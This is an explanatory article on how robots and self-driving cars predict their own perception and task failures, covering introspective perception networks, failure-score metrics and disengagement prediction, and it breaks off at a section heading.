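# How Robots Predict Their Own Failures and When They Hand Over to Humans

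## What does it mean for a robot to predict its own failures?

Robot self-assessment is any estimate by a robot's own software of whether the robot will succeed or fail. Engineers often build it as a second model that runs beside the ordinary software and scores how likely that software is to go wrong, so that the robot can slow down, stop, ask for help or hand over to a person. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes an early case, a small drone that flies between trees using one forward-facing camera. Software on a ground station turns the camera images into a depth map, an estimate of how far away the visible surfaces are. A planner then checks 78 candidate paths, each five metres long, against the map and picks the one with the best score. If the depth map leaves out a tree trunk, the planner treats that space as open and may pick a path through the trunk.

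Daftry and colleagues therefore added a second network, which takes in the raw images and outputs a number between 0 and 1. A high number means the depth map is probably unreliable. This lets the drone discard the depth map, though the second network doesn't repair it. When the number exceeds 0.5, the drone drops its plan and shifts sideways, up or down for three seconds without turning, because fast rotation and bad exposure are known weaknesses of its vision system. Normal planning resumes once the number falls.

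### Policies, monitors and competence

A policy is the rule or trained network that turns what a robot senses into actions. The drone's policy is a chain of separate modules. Many recent robot arms instead use a single vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that maps camera images and a verbal instruction to robot movements. A run is one attempt at a task, which papers often call a "rollout" or "episode". A monitor tracks a robot during a run and outputs a failure score or an alarm.

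Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) define failure prediction formally in *Progress Probes $P^2$*. Let $\tau_t$ be everything the robot has observed and done up to time $t$, and let $H$ be the time limit. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the robot reaches a successful state within $H$ steps and 0 otherwise. The monitor is a function $s(\tau_t)$ that returns a single number, which is higher when the run looks less like a successful one. The designer picks a threshold $\delta$, and the alarm sounds at the first $t$ for which $s(\tau_t) > \delta$. If the score never exceeds the threshold, the alarm time is infinite.

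Competence is how likely a robot is to complete a given task in a given situation. For example, *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) reports on a robot that was competent in corridors but incompetent in lab rooms. Competence also depends on a standard of success. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes competence in terms of an agent, a context, the outcomes and a standard for judging them, and separates what outcomes the agent achieves from how it achieves them. A delivery robot that scrapes along a wall but arrives on time would be competent in what it achieved but perhaps not in how it achieved it. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, uses "proficiency" to mean much the same thing. It adds that a robot first needs algorithms capable of the task, then a performance standard, and then an estimate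 of its own performance to compare with that standard.

Competence awareness goes further than self-assessment because the robot also acts on its estimate. *Introspective Autonomy*, a joint project of the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, aims to develop robots that learn which features of a task and its surroundings lead to success, and that give evidence for their level of confidence when they ask a person for help.

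### Before, during and after a task

A robot can assess itself before, during or after a task, and the evidence it has differs each time. In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues (2020) demonstrated all three on a Nao, a small humanoid robot that answered questions about its chances at each stage of an instructed task. Before the task, the robot has only past experience and what it can observe of the situation, but little is lost if it refuses. Afterwards, it has the whole record of the run, which comes too late to help that run but is useful for training.

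New observations during the task can invalidate the robot's first estimate of its competence. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a fast statistical test that compares what the robot observes with what its model predicted. The robot uses this test to decide when to reassess its competence, instead of reassessing at every step.

Assessment during a run also divides into failure prediction, which raises the alarm before the failure happens, and failure detection, which raises it once the failure has begun. The two are easy to confuse. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReAP* that a robot arm can look entirely normal when its next movement is about to ruin the task. Their monitor therefore computes one score for the current camera image and another for a forecast of the scene after the policy's proposed movements.

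### What can fail

When a robot has separate modules, it helps to identify which one failed. Perception fails when the robot's picture of the world is wrong, as with the missing tree trunk. Planning can fail even with a perfect map, for instance if none of the drone's 78 paths fits between the trees. Control fails when the robot does not carry out the chosen movement, for example because a gust pushes the drone off its path. A monitor that checks only perception will miss planning and control failures. In a VLA, one network handles perception and chooses the movements, so the boundaries largely disappear. Most monitors for such policies score the run as a whole.

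A system's uncertainty about its output also differs from the probability that its task will fail. Many vision algorithms estimate this uncertainty as a by-product. The drone's depth estimator attaches a variance to its distances. The average variance over the image could serve as an alarm, but it can be raised by a corner of the image that no path crosses, and it can be low when the estimator has missed a single branch at flying height. Daftry and colleagues instead defined failure by the task, training their second network to predict how many of the candidate paths the drone would correctly classify as safe or colliding from the depth map.

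Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, explain why the built-in estimates tend to mislead. Some uncertainty comes from a model that does not suit the input (epistemic uncertainty), and some comes from noise or missing information in the input (aleatoric uncertainty), such as a deep shadow. Formulas for a vision algorithm's error often assume that the algorithm has matched features between images correctly, so they give overconfident results when the matching is wrong. Detectors of unfamiliar input miss other errors, because a familiar scene can still be too dark or too noisy to interpret. Both groups instead pursue introspective perception, in which a learned model predicts from the raw sensor data when a robot's own perception will be wrong. The approach requires no knowledge of how the perception algorithm works internally.

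A task can also fail when the policy shows no sign of uncertainty. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a robot arm pour coffee beans into a bowl and found that beans could spill by chance even while the arm's movements stayed within the range of its training. Uncertainty about the output is still useful when it takes little computation to estimate. Daftry and colleagues expected that combining it with their separate failure model would work better than the failure model alone.

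### A short history

The idea of robot introspection took shape in the 2000s. In *Robot Introspection through Learned Hidden Markov Models*, Fox, Ghallab and colleagues (2006) used sensor logs from an indoor robot to learn a statistical model of its behaviour, which the robot could use to predict and explain what it was doing during a navigation task. Morris (2007), in *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments*, built a framework in which robots exploring mines tracked their own operating state. Later papers, including those of Daftry and of Cao, credit Morris with introducing the concept, although Fox and colleagues published a year earlier. In *Knowing When We Don't Know* (2013), Grimmett, Paul and colleagues tested which common types of image classifier gave suitably high uncertainty when they were wrong. Separate failure models like the drone's followed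 within a few years. Researchers then developed monitors for learned policies. Sentinel, first published in 2024 and described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether a policy's successive action plans agree with each other and uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the robot is making progress. By October 2026, Liu and colleagues could group existing monitors by whether they rely on departures from successful behaviour, uncertainty in the policy's actions, classifiers trained with labelled failures, or large pretrained models.

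### How researchers score self-assessment

The hit rate is the share of failed runs in which the monitor raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it raises one. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

Some papers count errors per moment instead of per run, which gives very different numbers. Suppose a monitor scores 20 images a second and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe images. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe ten-second run would be $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. Neighbouring images resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 1%.

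Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so a single pair of rates describes only one setting of the monitor. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all settings. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC is a popular headline figure, but it can make a monitor look better than it is. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.909 in simulation, but at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same monitor had caught only 19% of failures by the halfway point of a run and 64% by the end. Their AUROC uses the highest score from the whole run, so a late alarm counts as much as an early one.

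Warning time measures how early a monitor raises an alarm, but papers define it differently. Bhardwaj and colleagues formally define it as the average alarm time over the failures that the monitor caught. Liu and colleagues express it as a fraction of the run and count every missed failure as 1, as if the alarm came at the end. A monitor that catches half of all failures a fifth of the way through the run and misses the rest would score 0.2 by the first method and 0.6 by the second. Neither figure separates prediction from detection, since an alarm at 60% of a run is not a prediction if the cup fell at 50%.

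Liu and colleagues also combine accuracy and earliness in one score. It averages the credit for caught failures, which shrinks the later the alarm comes, with the share of successful runs that had no false alarm. The baseline is 0.5, because a monitor gets that score if it never raises an alarm or if it raises one at the start of every run.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency, so that 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. To measure calibration error, researchers usually sort predictions into groups by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the actual success rate, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

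$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{confidence}_b - \text{success rate}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. If a robot reports 80% confidence before each of 100 runs and completes 65, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points. AUROC does not measure this gap. A monitor that put the probability of failure at 2% for every success and 4% for every failure would have a perfect AUROC but be useless to a planner that weighs both the probability and the severity of a crash. Grimmett and colleagues give a related example of a traffic light that five classifiers mistook for background. Some classifiers were close to certain, while others were unsure enough that a car could have slowed down or looked again.

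The last common measure is a curve of error against the share of cases accepted. Daftry and colleagues sort the test images from most to least reliable according to the second network, then compute the average depth error on only the top share. If the network's scores are informative, the error is low when they keep few images and rises as they keep more, whereas worthless scores produce a flat curve. The curve shows how much accuracy a robot gains for each image it declines to use, which is close to what an operator wants to know.

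### Why most alarms can be false

Hit rate and false-alarm rate do not depend on how often the robot fails. Precision does, heavily. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 runs fail, and that a monitor catches 90% of failures with a 10% false-alarm rate. There are 50 failures, of which it catches 45. There are 950 successes, and it raises an alarm in 95 of them. So 45 of 140 alarms are right, about a third. In general, with failure share $p$, hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$:

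$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

The table applies the same monitor to robots that fail more or less often.

| Failures per 1,000 runs | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Most published tests fall near the top of this table. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose their test runs so that half were failures, and the policies that Liu and colleagues monitored in simulation failed in roughly 20% to 52% of runs. Including many failures makes sense for comparing monitors, because estimates based on only a few would be noisy. But such tests are a poor guide to the alarms an operator would see from a robot that mostly works. At the 64% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate from Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulation, a robot that failed in 5% of runs would trigger 32 true alarms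 and about 48 false ones per 1,000 runs.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after each alarm. For the drone, a false alarm means a few seconds of drifting sideways. If a person has to come to a screen for each alarm, two false alarms for every real one may be enough for people to stop taking the alarms seriously.

### Why unfamiliar conditions are the hard case

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model's training or calibration data were collected and the conditions in which the model now operates. Rabiee and Biswas give the example of an image network trained only on outdoor scenes that then has to interpret an indoor one.

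Grimmett and colleagues note that robots routinely meet conditions unlike their training data, since no training set fully represents continuous operation in the real world. Self-assessment would be most valuable in these conditions, because failures are likely. But the monitor is usually a learned model too, often trained on data from the same places as the policy, so conditions that cause errors in the policy can also cause errors in the monitor. Thresholds have the same weakness. Conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from past scores, keeps its chosen error rate only if new cases resemble past ones.

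A robot can try to recognise when a place is unfamiliar and treat that alone as a warning. The method in *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* does this and asks a person for feedback when the surroundings are unknown. An unfamiliar place is not necessarily dangerous. During one flight, the drone's second network raised an alarm over open ground, which it had not seen in training. Daftry and colleagues had no reference measurements from the flight, so they could not check whether the depth map there was wrong.

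## Can a robot tell from its camera images that its perception will fail?

A robot can often predict perception errors from images alone if it has learned from enough labelled examples of those errors. Daftry and colleagues got the forest drone's labels from a better sensor, a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views. They mounted it beside the drone's own camera. During data-collection flights, they ran two pipelines in parallel to sort candidate paths into safe and colliding, one using the drone's usual depth map and the other using stereo depth. They treated the stereo answer as correct, so they could score the usual pipeline's sorting of the paths in each image without annotating hours of video by hand.

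They collected 60,000 images in summer and winter, in woods of varying density, and used 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. They split the data into continuous stretches of video instead of shuffling the images. Shuffling would have put near-copies of training images into the validation set and made the results look better than they were.

### The drone's failure score

The drone's second network has two streams. One takes a single video frame. The other takes optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moved over several consecutive frames. Optical flow makes fast rotation easy to detect. A final layer merges the streams into a list of features, and a support vector machine, a much simpler learned model, turns these into the failure score. The sideways manoeuvre the drone makes when the score passes 0.5 also lets the camera take pictures under different conditions.

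When Daftry and colleagues discarded the images with the worst scores, the depth error on the rest was well below what random discarding would give. The score was also informative for two other depth estimators, a neural network and a regression method. It worked better than the depth estimators' own average variance for choosing which images to discard. Daftry and colleagues published these results as curves, without a summary number for the size of the advantage.

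They then flew the drone through forest at 1.5 metres per second, on a light tether that federal rules required. A pilot took over whenever a crash looked inevitable. With the failure score in use, the drone flew an average of more than 1,000 metres, or about 11 minutes, without an intervention. This was further than it flew without the score, and the difference was larger in dense woods. Some of the gain could have come from the manoeuvre itself, because Daftry and colleagues did not report flights in which the drone made the same manoeuvre at random times.

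### Judging the image or the system's own confidence

*IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) describes two earlier approaches. In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) trained a classifier on labelled images to predict whether a separate vision system would succeed. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel, Paul and Posner (2016) used the uncertainty of the perception classifier itself, measured for example by disagreement within a group of classifiers trained for the same task.

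Daftry and colleagues agreed with Zhang, arguing that a robot may be able to recognise a difficult image even when it cannot interpret it, and can then reject the image before spending time processing it. A confidence estimate taken from the vision system, however, can inherit that system's flaws. With their least accurate depth estimator, the regression method, the variance predicted failure little better than chance.

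In 2023, Rabiee and Biswas ran a stronger test of both approaches on a neural network that estimates depth from stereo images. They counted a pixel as a failure if its depth was wrong by more than a metre. They compared the second network with an ensemble and with dropout. The ensemble was three copies of the depth network trained from different random starting points, and their disagreement served as the uncertainty. Dropout runs one network three times with different units switched off at random. They tested the ensemble and dropout both untuned and with one setting tuned on the training data. The table gives F1, a score that combines precision and hit rate, for the simulated city where the networks were trained and for a simulated neighbourhood that was new to them.

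| Method | F1, familiar city | F1, new neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Second network | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble, tuned | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Ensemble, untuned | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Dropout, tuned | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Dropout, untuned | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The second network clearly beat both untuned methods, which predicted too few failures. The tuned ensemble beat the second network in both places, and tuned dropout beat it in the new neighbourhood. However, the second network gave better probabilities, measured by log-likelihood, which is higher when a method assigns high probability to what actually happened.

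So judging the input does not always work better. Tuning would not have improved the variance's results in Daftry's comparison, because the error curves depend only on the order in which images are ranked as doubtful. In the 2023 test, tuning added the same constant to every pixel's variance, which changes the stated probabilities but not that order. More likely, the variance in Daftry's test was a poor signal, while three separately trained networks produce a good one.

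The second network is still faster and uses less memory, taking 17 milliseconds per image and 17 megabytes, against 245 milliseconds and 222 megabytes for the ensemble. These figures somewhat overstate the difference in time, because the ensemble's time includes estimating the depth, which a robot with a second network has to do separately. If each of the ensemble's three copies takes a third of the time, estimating the depth once and running the second network takes about 98 milliseconds in total. A second network can also be used with perception software that is not a neural network and so cannot be retrained from a different random start.

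### Which part of the image is misleading?

A single score for the whole image can indicate that a drone should discard its depth map, but not which direction is still safe. Introspective vision for obstacle avoidance (IVOA) scores small regions instead. It predicts the errors of a stereo obstacle detector on a wheeled robot. IVOA divides each image into overlapping squares of 100 by 100 pixels and estimates for each one the probability that the detector will miss an obstacle, report one that isn't there, correctly find one, or correctly find none. Separating the two kinds of error is useful for planning because a missed obstacle can cause a collision, while a false one usually causes a detour or leaves the robot stuck.

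To label the training data, Rabiee and Biswas compared the stereo detector with a Kinect depth camera. For each point on a grid on the floor ahead, they checked whether both found the surrounding 10 centimetres clear. Over 1.4 kilometres of driving, indoors and outdoors, this produced about 6 million labelled squares. The robot needs the Kinect only for training, so the owner of a fleet could fit the better sensor to a few robots and copy the trained network to the rest.

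IVOA also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions by running each square through the network 20 times with dropout. Rabiee and Biswas kept only the 70% of squares with the least uncertainty, which leaves the robot with no prediction for the other 30%. On the squares they kept, the network predicted the detector's behaviour with over 96% accuracy, about 6% better than on all the squares.

The researchers grouped the predicted failures by similarity and found two main causes, which were reflections and glare, and the dark strips at the bottom of walls. They also trained IVOA on a different stereo algorithm. In one scene, both algorithms mistook a reflection on the floor for an obstacle, but only the original missed a wall without texture. IVOA predicted both outcomes correctly, which suggests that the network had learned the weaknesses of a particular algorithm, not just which images look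 difficult. The experiment used recordings from a robot that a person drove with a joystick, so it did not show whether the predictions prevent collisions.

### Giving unreliable features less weight

Predictions about image regions can also improve perception directly. Visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) is software that builds a map and tracks the camera's position by following distinctive points, called features, from one image to the next. It uses its estimates of the map and camera position to calculate where each feature should appear in an image. The distance between that point and where the feature actually appears is the reprojection error, and the software adjusts these estimates to make the errors small overall.

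Standard visual SLAM assumes that errors follow the same pattern everywhere in the image. Rabiee and Biswas (2020), in *IV-SLAM*, point out that this is false. A sharp, stationary corner is easy to locate, while a corner of the robot's own shadow looks just as sharp but moves with the robot. Their system, IV-SLAM, trains a network to predict a cost $c$ between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where a higher cost means a less reliable feature. It then takes fewer features from high-cost regions and limits the influence of those that remain. The penalty for an error grows with the square of the error up to a cutoff $\delta$, and more slowly beyond it. IV-SLAM lowers the cutoff as the cost rises:

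$$\delta = \frac{1-c}{1+c}\,\delta_{\max}$$

A feature with a cost of 0.5 gets a third of the maximum cutoff, so a large error there has much less effect on the estimated position.

The training labels are the reprojection errors from ordinary visual SLAM. These errors are only meaningful when SLAM's position estimate is roughly right, so Rabiee and Biswas discarded images where that estimate disagreed with one from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The lidar therefore did not have to be accurate enough to label individual features.

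The IV-SLAM paper compares ORB-SLAM, a widely used visual SLAM program, with and without IV-SLAM on recorded data. On KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, the average position error was 0.77% in both cases. KITTI has few difficult scenes, and ORB-SLAM never lost track there. On over 7 kilometres of campus recordings with glare, shadows and pedestrians, adding IV-SLAM raised the average distance between tracking failures from 357 to 621 metres and reduced the position error from 9.2% to 5.9%.

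Discounting features can cause tracking to fail when there are few of them. Rabiee and Biswas (2023) report that IV-SLAM lost track more often than plain ORB-SLAM on two simulated drives. During fast turns, IV-SLAM rejected doubtful features on the asphalt and could not find enough replacements, while ORB-SLAM kept tracking, but inaccurately.

### Planning a route around expected failures

The drone reacts to an alarm after its camera has captured the difficult image. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) uses failure predictions earlier, when the robot chooses its route. The method, CPIP, represents the environment as a network of places joined by route segments. Each segment has an expected travel time and a probability of failure, and each type of failure has a recovery penalty. The planner looks for the route with the lowest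 expected total. Suppose a corridor takes 60 seconds, but the robot has a 10% risk of getting stuck there, which would add 300 seconds. The expected time is 90 seconds, so a detour with an expected time of 80 seconds is better.

The hard part is estimating the failure probabilities. A network trained to predict crashes directly from images would need many crashes, which are rare and expensive. CPIP splits the problem in two:

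$$p(\text{failure} \mid \text{image}) = \int p(\text{failure} \mid \phi)\; p(\phi \mid \text{image})\, d\phi$$

Here $\phi$ stands for image features associated with perception errors. The term $p(\phi \mid \text{image})$ describes which parts of the image will cause depth estimation errors. The robot can learn this from ordinary driving with a depth camera, because small depth errors are common and most are harmless. Only $p(\text{failure} \mid \phi)$, the chance that such errors will make the robot fail, requires examples of failed navigation.

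The model for this last step also has less to learn. One network receives the image with everything except the suspicious patches blacked out, so it cannot just memorise what the training building looked like. A second network processes each patch separately. CPIP accepts a predicted failure only if the outputs of both networks support it.

The robot updates its estimate for a segment each time it passes. If $\ell$ is the logarithm of the odds of failure, $\ell_0$ its starting value, and $p_t$ the probability of failure from the latest images, the update is:

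$$\ell_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} + \ell_{t-1} - \ell_0$$

With a starting probability of 1%, one pass with $p_t = 50\%$ raises the estimate to 50%, and another identical pass raises it to 99%. The formula treats each pass as independent evidence, but two views of the same wall under the same light are not independent, so the estimate can become too certain. Actual failures reported by a person or a sensor update the estimate through the same formula.

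Rabiee and colleagues compared CPIP with a method by Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2014) that counts how often the robot has failed on each segment. That method requires no assumptions about the cause of a failure, but the robot must fail in a place before it learns to avoid it, and the counts are useless in a new building. In the table, catastrophic failures are those that a person cannot fix during the task, such as collisions.

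| Test environment | Tasks | Tasks completed, CPIP | Tasks completed, counting | Catastrophic failures avoided, CPIP | Catastrophic failures avoided, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated town | 100 | 97% | 83% | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Indoor maze, real robot | 11 | 100% | 73% | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Floor of a building, real robot | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The real robot's results agree with the simulation, but they rest on differences of three tasks in the maze and four on the building floor. In simulation, the percentages imply 3 failures with CPIP and 17 with counting, including the milder failures where the robot got stuck but a person could free it. The test areas contained textureless obstacles and reflective surfaces, which can mislead stereo vision. CPIP would have less of an advantage in a building where most failures had other causes, such as a slipping wheel.

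Rabiee and colleagues also tested their decision to separate perception errors from navigation failures. They trained a single network to predict failures directly from the full images, using the same simulated data. It did about as well as CPIP in the environment where both had trained but much worse in a new one, which supports their reason for the separation. Still, CPIP correctly predicted only a little over 70% of failures in the new environment, and most of its mistakes involved obstacles that looked very different from those in training.

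### What the second network depends on

All these systems need a way to find perception errors without a person labelling them. The simplest is to use a better sensor, but the Kinect stops working properly in strong sunlight, so IVOA's outdoor training data came from times with little sun. A surface that both sensors miss also gets the label "correctly clear", and the network then learns that it is safe. Rabiee and Biswas suggest that a robot without a better sensor could reprocess its recordings with a slower, more accurate algorithm, or check whether its estimates stay consistent as it moves. A consistency check would miss an error that is the same from every angle.

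The labels also record the errors of only one version of the perception software. If developers retrain or replace that software, its errors change and the second network needs retraining too. Rabiee and Biswas expect brief further training to be enough after a small update.

Rabiee and Biswas argue that the second network need not be wrong on the same images as the perception system, because its task is easier. For example, a network may recognise that an image is too dark to measure depth from. This argument is convincing when the image lacks information, but less so when it shows an unfamiliar object, because neither network has learned about that object. They also tried averaging three versions of the second network in the new neighbourhood. The probabilities improved very slightly, but F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.64.

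### Work since 2025

The experiments above date from 2016 to 2023 and mostly used small image networks, so their numbers may not apply to the large pretrained models that many robots now use. Mohan (2026), in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, writes that perception models still often produce overconfident results that lead to planning failures. His methods estimate how reliable each type of sensor is so that the robot can choose which ones to combine. They also distinguish known objects from unknown ones. *InFeR* (2025) addresses resilience to failure in robots that navigate with learned visual control.

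Other researchers want the robot to look again when it is unsure what it sees. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) concerns mobile robots with arms that follow instructions in everyday language, such as putting firewood in a basket. The robot is meant to assess its uncertainty about what it sees, move to a better view if the current one is not enough, and make a new plan if an action fails. The drone's sideways manoeuvre was a crude form of looking again, using a fixed set of movements that its designers chose by hand.

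## Can a self-driving car predict when it will need a human?

Experimental monitors can predict many of the moments when a self-driving car will need a human, some of them seven seconds ahead, but they raise frequent false alarms. A driver who has been looking away needs time to take over, so the monitor has to assess the next few seconds of driving, not just the current image as the drone's monitor did.

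Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, describe what they believed was the first attempt to predict the failures of a driving policy. Their policy takes in four recent frames from a roof-mounted camera, along with the car's recent speed and steering, and outputs a speed and a steering-wheel angle. A second network of the same basic design learns to predict when those outputs will be wrong, which here means different from what the human driver did. If $A_t$ and $S_t$ are the human's steering angle and speed, and $\bar{A}_t$ and $\bar{S}_t$ are the policy's, the policy fails at time $t$ when

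$$|A_t - \bar{A}_t| \ge T_a \quad \text{or} \quad |S_t - \bar{S}_t| \ge T_s$$

where $T_a$ and $T_s$ are thresholds that the designer picks. The second network labels a scene hazardous if it expects a failure at any point in the next two seconds, and safe otherwise. The car would drive itself through safe scenes and involve the driver in hazardous ones.

Hecker and colleagues split about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into thirds. They used one third to train the policy, another to train the failure predictor and the last to test both. The predictor needed its own data because a policy makes unusually few errors on the examples it learned from.

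In the test, the researchers handed the scenes with the worst failure scores to the human driver and varied how much of the driving the human did. They compared this with handing over at regular intervals for the same total time. The table shows the gain in safety over regular handovers for three definitions of failure.

| Share of driving done by the human | Failure = 5° or 2 km/h off | Failure = 7° or 3 km/h off | Failure = 10° or 5 km/h off |
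|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.9% | +23.1% | +52.5% |
| 25% | +19.0% | +64.7% | +153.7% |
| 40% | +34.9% | +116.2% | +349.9% |

The gain appears to compare how many failures remain under each method. Handing over a quarter of the driving at regular intervals should leave about 75% of the failures. On this reading, the learned score would leave about 30% under the loosest definition and 63% under the strictest. It also did better than an uncertainty estimate from dropout.

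The strictest definition probably counts many differences that don't matter, such as small variations in a person's speed. The policy also had no planned route, so some of its "failures" at junctions occurred only because it had no information about which way the driver was going to turn. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because Hecker and colleagues could rank all the scenes before choosing which to hand over, while a car on the road needs a threshold set in advance.

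### Learning from disengagements

A disengagement occurs when a self-driving system stops driving and a human takes over, either because the system gives up control or because the safety driver intervenes. Disengagements are closer to real failures than small steering differences are, and companies already collect them during test drives. For his 2022 dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, Kuhn used six months of recordings from BMW prototypes on city streets and highways near Munich, with 2,549 disengagements. He took the ten seconds before each disengagement and an equal number of ten-second stretches chosen at random from undisturbed driving.

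Kuhn trained three classifiers, each using the last three seconds of data. The first uses the car's speed, steering angle, acceleration and rate of turning. On average, the cars began to brake harder about six seconds before a disengagement.

The second classifier uses the car's planned trajectories. The car makes a new plan ten times a second, and each plan covers the next three seconds. Near a difficult obstacle, the car may still be driving straight while its plans switch between passing on the left and on the right. The plans also curved more sharply before disengagements than in normal driving. This classifier did better than the motion classifier until about three seconds before the disengagement, when the difficulty began to show in the car's actual movements.

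The third classifier uses camera images. Kuhn subtracted frames taken a second apart, so that moving objects stood out, and passed the result to a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs. He combined the classifiers by averaging their failure probabilities.

| Input | Accuracy | AUROC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's motion | 78.8% | 0.852 | 3.8 ms |
| Planned trajectories | 79.6% | 0.872 | 5.9 ms |
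| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 | 59.5 ms |
| Images and trajectories | 88.8% | 0.956 | 65.4 ms |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 | 69.2 ms |

The combined monitor predicted over 86% of failures seven seconds before a disengagement, with a false-alarm rate under 15%. Adding a second input to the images produced most of the improvement, and adding a third helped little.

Kuhn also tested two methods that need no recorded failures. One measures disagreement among five networks and reached 63.1% accuracy on a test where guessing gives 50%. The other measures how far the car's steering differs from a separately trained network's and reached 56.6%. Fridman and colleagues, who developed this second method, had reported 90% accuracy five seconds ahead on a Tesla. A method that works on one car can evidently do little better than chance on another, at least when someone else rebuilds it with less data.

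### What a 15% false-alarm rate means on the road

Half of the sequences in Kuhn's test set ended in a disengagement, a far higher share than on the road, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to real use. The false-alarm rate should still apply to similar cars on similar roads, because he randomly sampled the sequences without a disengagement.

The monitor produces ten scores a second. If 15% of the scores during uneventful driving are false alarms, the alarm is on for nine minutes of every uneventful hour. How many separate alarms this makes depends on how long each one lasts. With seven seconds per alarm, there would be about 77 an hour:

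$$\frac{0.15 \times 3600\ \text{seconds}}{7\ \text{seconds}} \approx 77$$

Treating each seven-second window as a separate test with a 15% chance of a false alarm gives the same number. The actual alarms could be fewer and longer, because successive scores share most of their data and Kuhn averaged the scores over three seconds.

Drivers would not tolerate 77 unnecessary requests an hour, and neither would the remote staff who help driverless cars. Kuhn suggests that the car could instead drive more cautiously when the failure probability is high. Nine minutes of slower driving an hour might be acceptable, but he did not test whether it would prevent disengagements.

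It is also unclear how much the monitor learned about failures and how much about difficult places. The motion classifier tended to treat low speed as a sign of failure, so it missed disengagements at higher speeds and raised false alarms when the car was driving slowly without trouble. In example images, the camera classifier based its decisions on traffic lights and nearby cars. A monitor that only recognised busy junctions could score well when disengagements are compared with randomly chosen driving, because much of that driving is easy. A harder test would compare each disengagement with an uneventful drive through the same junction.

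### Why disengagements are imperfect labels

Kuhn notes that not every disengagement would have led to a crash. Once the safety driver takes over, nobody can observe what the car would have done, so a nervous driver produces more "failures" than a relaxed one in the same car. His data also mix disengagements started by the driver with those started by the car. The ones started by the driver are more important to predict, because the car would otherwise have kept going. He left separating the two kinds to future work.

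Companies rarely publish recordings of disengagements. The best-known public source of information about them is the annual reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles has required from companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads. Under the testing rules, a disengagement counts if the system detected a failure of its own technology or if the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. The reports list the miles driven and briefly describe each event. They don't include camera images or other sensor data, so they can't be used to train a monitor like Kuhn's.

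They are also weak evidence for comparing companies. Each company decides for itself which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company that tests in dense city traffic will have more disengagements per mile than one that tests the same software on quiet roads. The reports cover only testing in California, so they leave out driving in other states and commercial service under a deployment permit. In 2025, the department proposed an overhaul of its rules for self-driving vehicles, including what companies must report.

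### Monitoring the car's perception

A monitor that predicts disengagements does not identify which part of the car is failing, so Kuhn also built monitors for perception alone. One checks semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. As in IVOA, a second network learns from recorded errors, in this case to predict which pixels have the wrong label. It did better than uncertainty estimates on average, but worse on classes with few training examples. This is a serious weakness in traffic, where an unusual object may be the most dangerous thing in view. On simulated video, a version of the monitor also predicted labelling errors up to half a second ahead.

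Another of Kuhn's systems estimates how well the camera and lidar will each work on the current scene, then gives the less reliable sensor less weight. He tested it on detecting objects in the KITTI driving recordings and scored it by the average overlap between the detected and true outlines, where 100% is a perfect match.

| Detector | All scenes | Scenes with low predicted camera reliability | Scenes with low predicted lidar reliability |
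|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 67.6% | 16.4% | 42.5% |
| Lidar only | 73.3% | 57.8% | 43.3% |
| Both, standard | 78.7% | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Both, weighted by predicted reliability | 82.3% | 67.2% | 66.8% |

The camera detector's score fell to 16.4% on images that its monitor had rated as unreliable, so the monitor did identify difficult images. Weighting the sensors helped most when the lidar was unreliable. However, each sensor gets a single weight for the whole scene. The lidar was usually the better sensor but was sometimes worse for small objects such as bicycles, and weighting could then make detection worse.

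### Which errors affect the car's driving?

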